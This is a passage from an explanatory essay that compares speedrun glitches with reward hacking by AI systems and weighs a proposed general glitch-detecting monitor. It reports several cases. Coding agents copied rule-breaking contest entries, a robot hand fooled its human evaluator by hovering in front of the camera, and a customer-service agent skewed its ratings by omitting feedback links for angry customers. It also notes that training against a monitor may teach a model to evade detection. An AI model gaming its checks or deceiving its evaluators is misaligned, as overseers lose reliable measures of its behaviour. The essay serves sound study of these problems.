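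Most entrants in Parameter Golf used coding agents, which made invalid approaches spread. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* explains that when an entry that broke the rules got a very good score, other agents sometimes copied it and developed it further. Some days brought hundreds of entries, so the staff built a bot to flag suspicious ones for people to review. Speedrunners copy each other's glitches too, but they usually know what the community has decided about them.

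### Openness and judgement

Runners normally show how they did a trick, because other people want to learn it and moderators want to check it. The o3 cases were also fairly open, since the model described its tricks in comments and in its reasoning, which made them easy to recognise. But models lack the incentive of a runner, who gains respect by explaining a new glitch. METR fears that training against a monitor could remove this openness without removing the hacking.

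A bigger difference is who or what decides that the task is complete. A game's code starts the credits, so players can't reach them by deceiving a judge. Many AI systems instead learn from ratings by people or other models. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it had a grip.

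In one of the eight settings in the 2026 study, a customer service agent is supposed to end every conversation by sending the customer a link to rate it. The agent games the task if it omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. The ratings it receives may all be sincere, but they no longer reflect how it treats its customers.

The speedrunning record has few good counterparts to these cases. A spliced video also creates a false impression, but communities treat it as fraud. Judges at TASVideos decide whether a glitched ending counts, and runners argue with them, but both sides can examine the same input file and code. A person rating a long answer or finished research often has nothing so exact to check. Evidence from speedrunning therefore applies most directly to AI tasks that a program scores, such as writing code that passes tests or runs quickly.

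### Could a program detect glitches in general?

The online post *Speedrun ruiner research idea* proposes a program that monitors the memory of any game, detects glitches and blocks them. If it worked against skilled speedrunners trying to break games, it might also stop AI systems from exploiting flaws in their training environments, as long as those systems were not too powerful.

The post's scoring formula would give the program ten points for each glitch it blocked, multiplied by the glitch's importance, and subtract five times the benefit of any clever but legitimate play it blocked. The program would also lose points if it needed many hours of clean play as examples, and lose part of its score if it slowed the game down. It would score −1 if it made the game unplayable.

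The poster had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier and estimated an 80% chance that it was worth doing, a 25% chance that anyone could build such a tool for games, and a 50% chance that the methods would transfer to AI training. If the 50% estimate is conditional on the tool working, the chance that the tool works and its methods transfer is about one in eight.

One commenter thought the idea was close to impossible. The poster answered that the program could find where a game stores the player's position, score and inventory, and watch for sudden changes. The commenter found this more plausible for a single game. The program would probably catch Mario's fastest trips through walls, but doors, pipes and ordinary deaths also move a character suddenly. It could easily miss the arrow method in *The Wind Waker*, because Link walks normally past a barrier that failed to load.

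Another commenter objected that if people can teach a model to recognise something as vague as a glitch, they could train the AI system directly to avoid glitches, and if they can't, the detector won't work. The poster replied that the detector would have different strengths, need few resources, and could be one safeguard among several. This is a fair answer, since a check can be useful without being perfect or unique. But METR's warning applies too, because an AI system trained against a detector may learn to avoid being detected.

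A third objection was that people might want some behaviour that looks like a glitch. The commenter worried that banning such behaviour in very powerful AI systems could rule out things people would turn out to value, such as extremely good virtual worlds. The poster did not intend the tool for such systems, but the problem also arises on a small scale, because the formula penalises the program for blocking clever play and someone has to decide what counts as clever.

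Runners' experience with glitchless categories suggests that the hardest part of building a detector for all games would be defining what counts as a glitch. Players of some games, such as *Ocarina of Time*, can't agree on this themselves. Existing checks are narrower. Luo and colleagues know which information an agent is not supposed to see, and OpenAI's bot only had to flag entries for a person to review.
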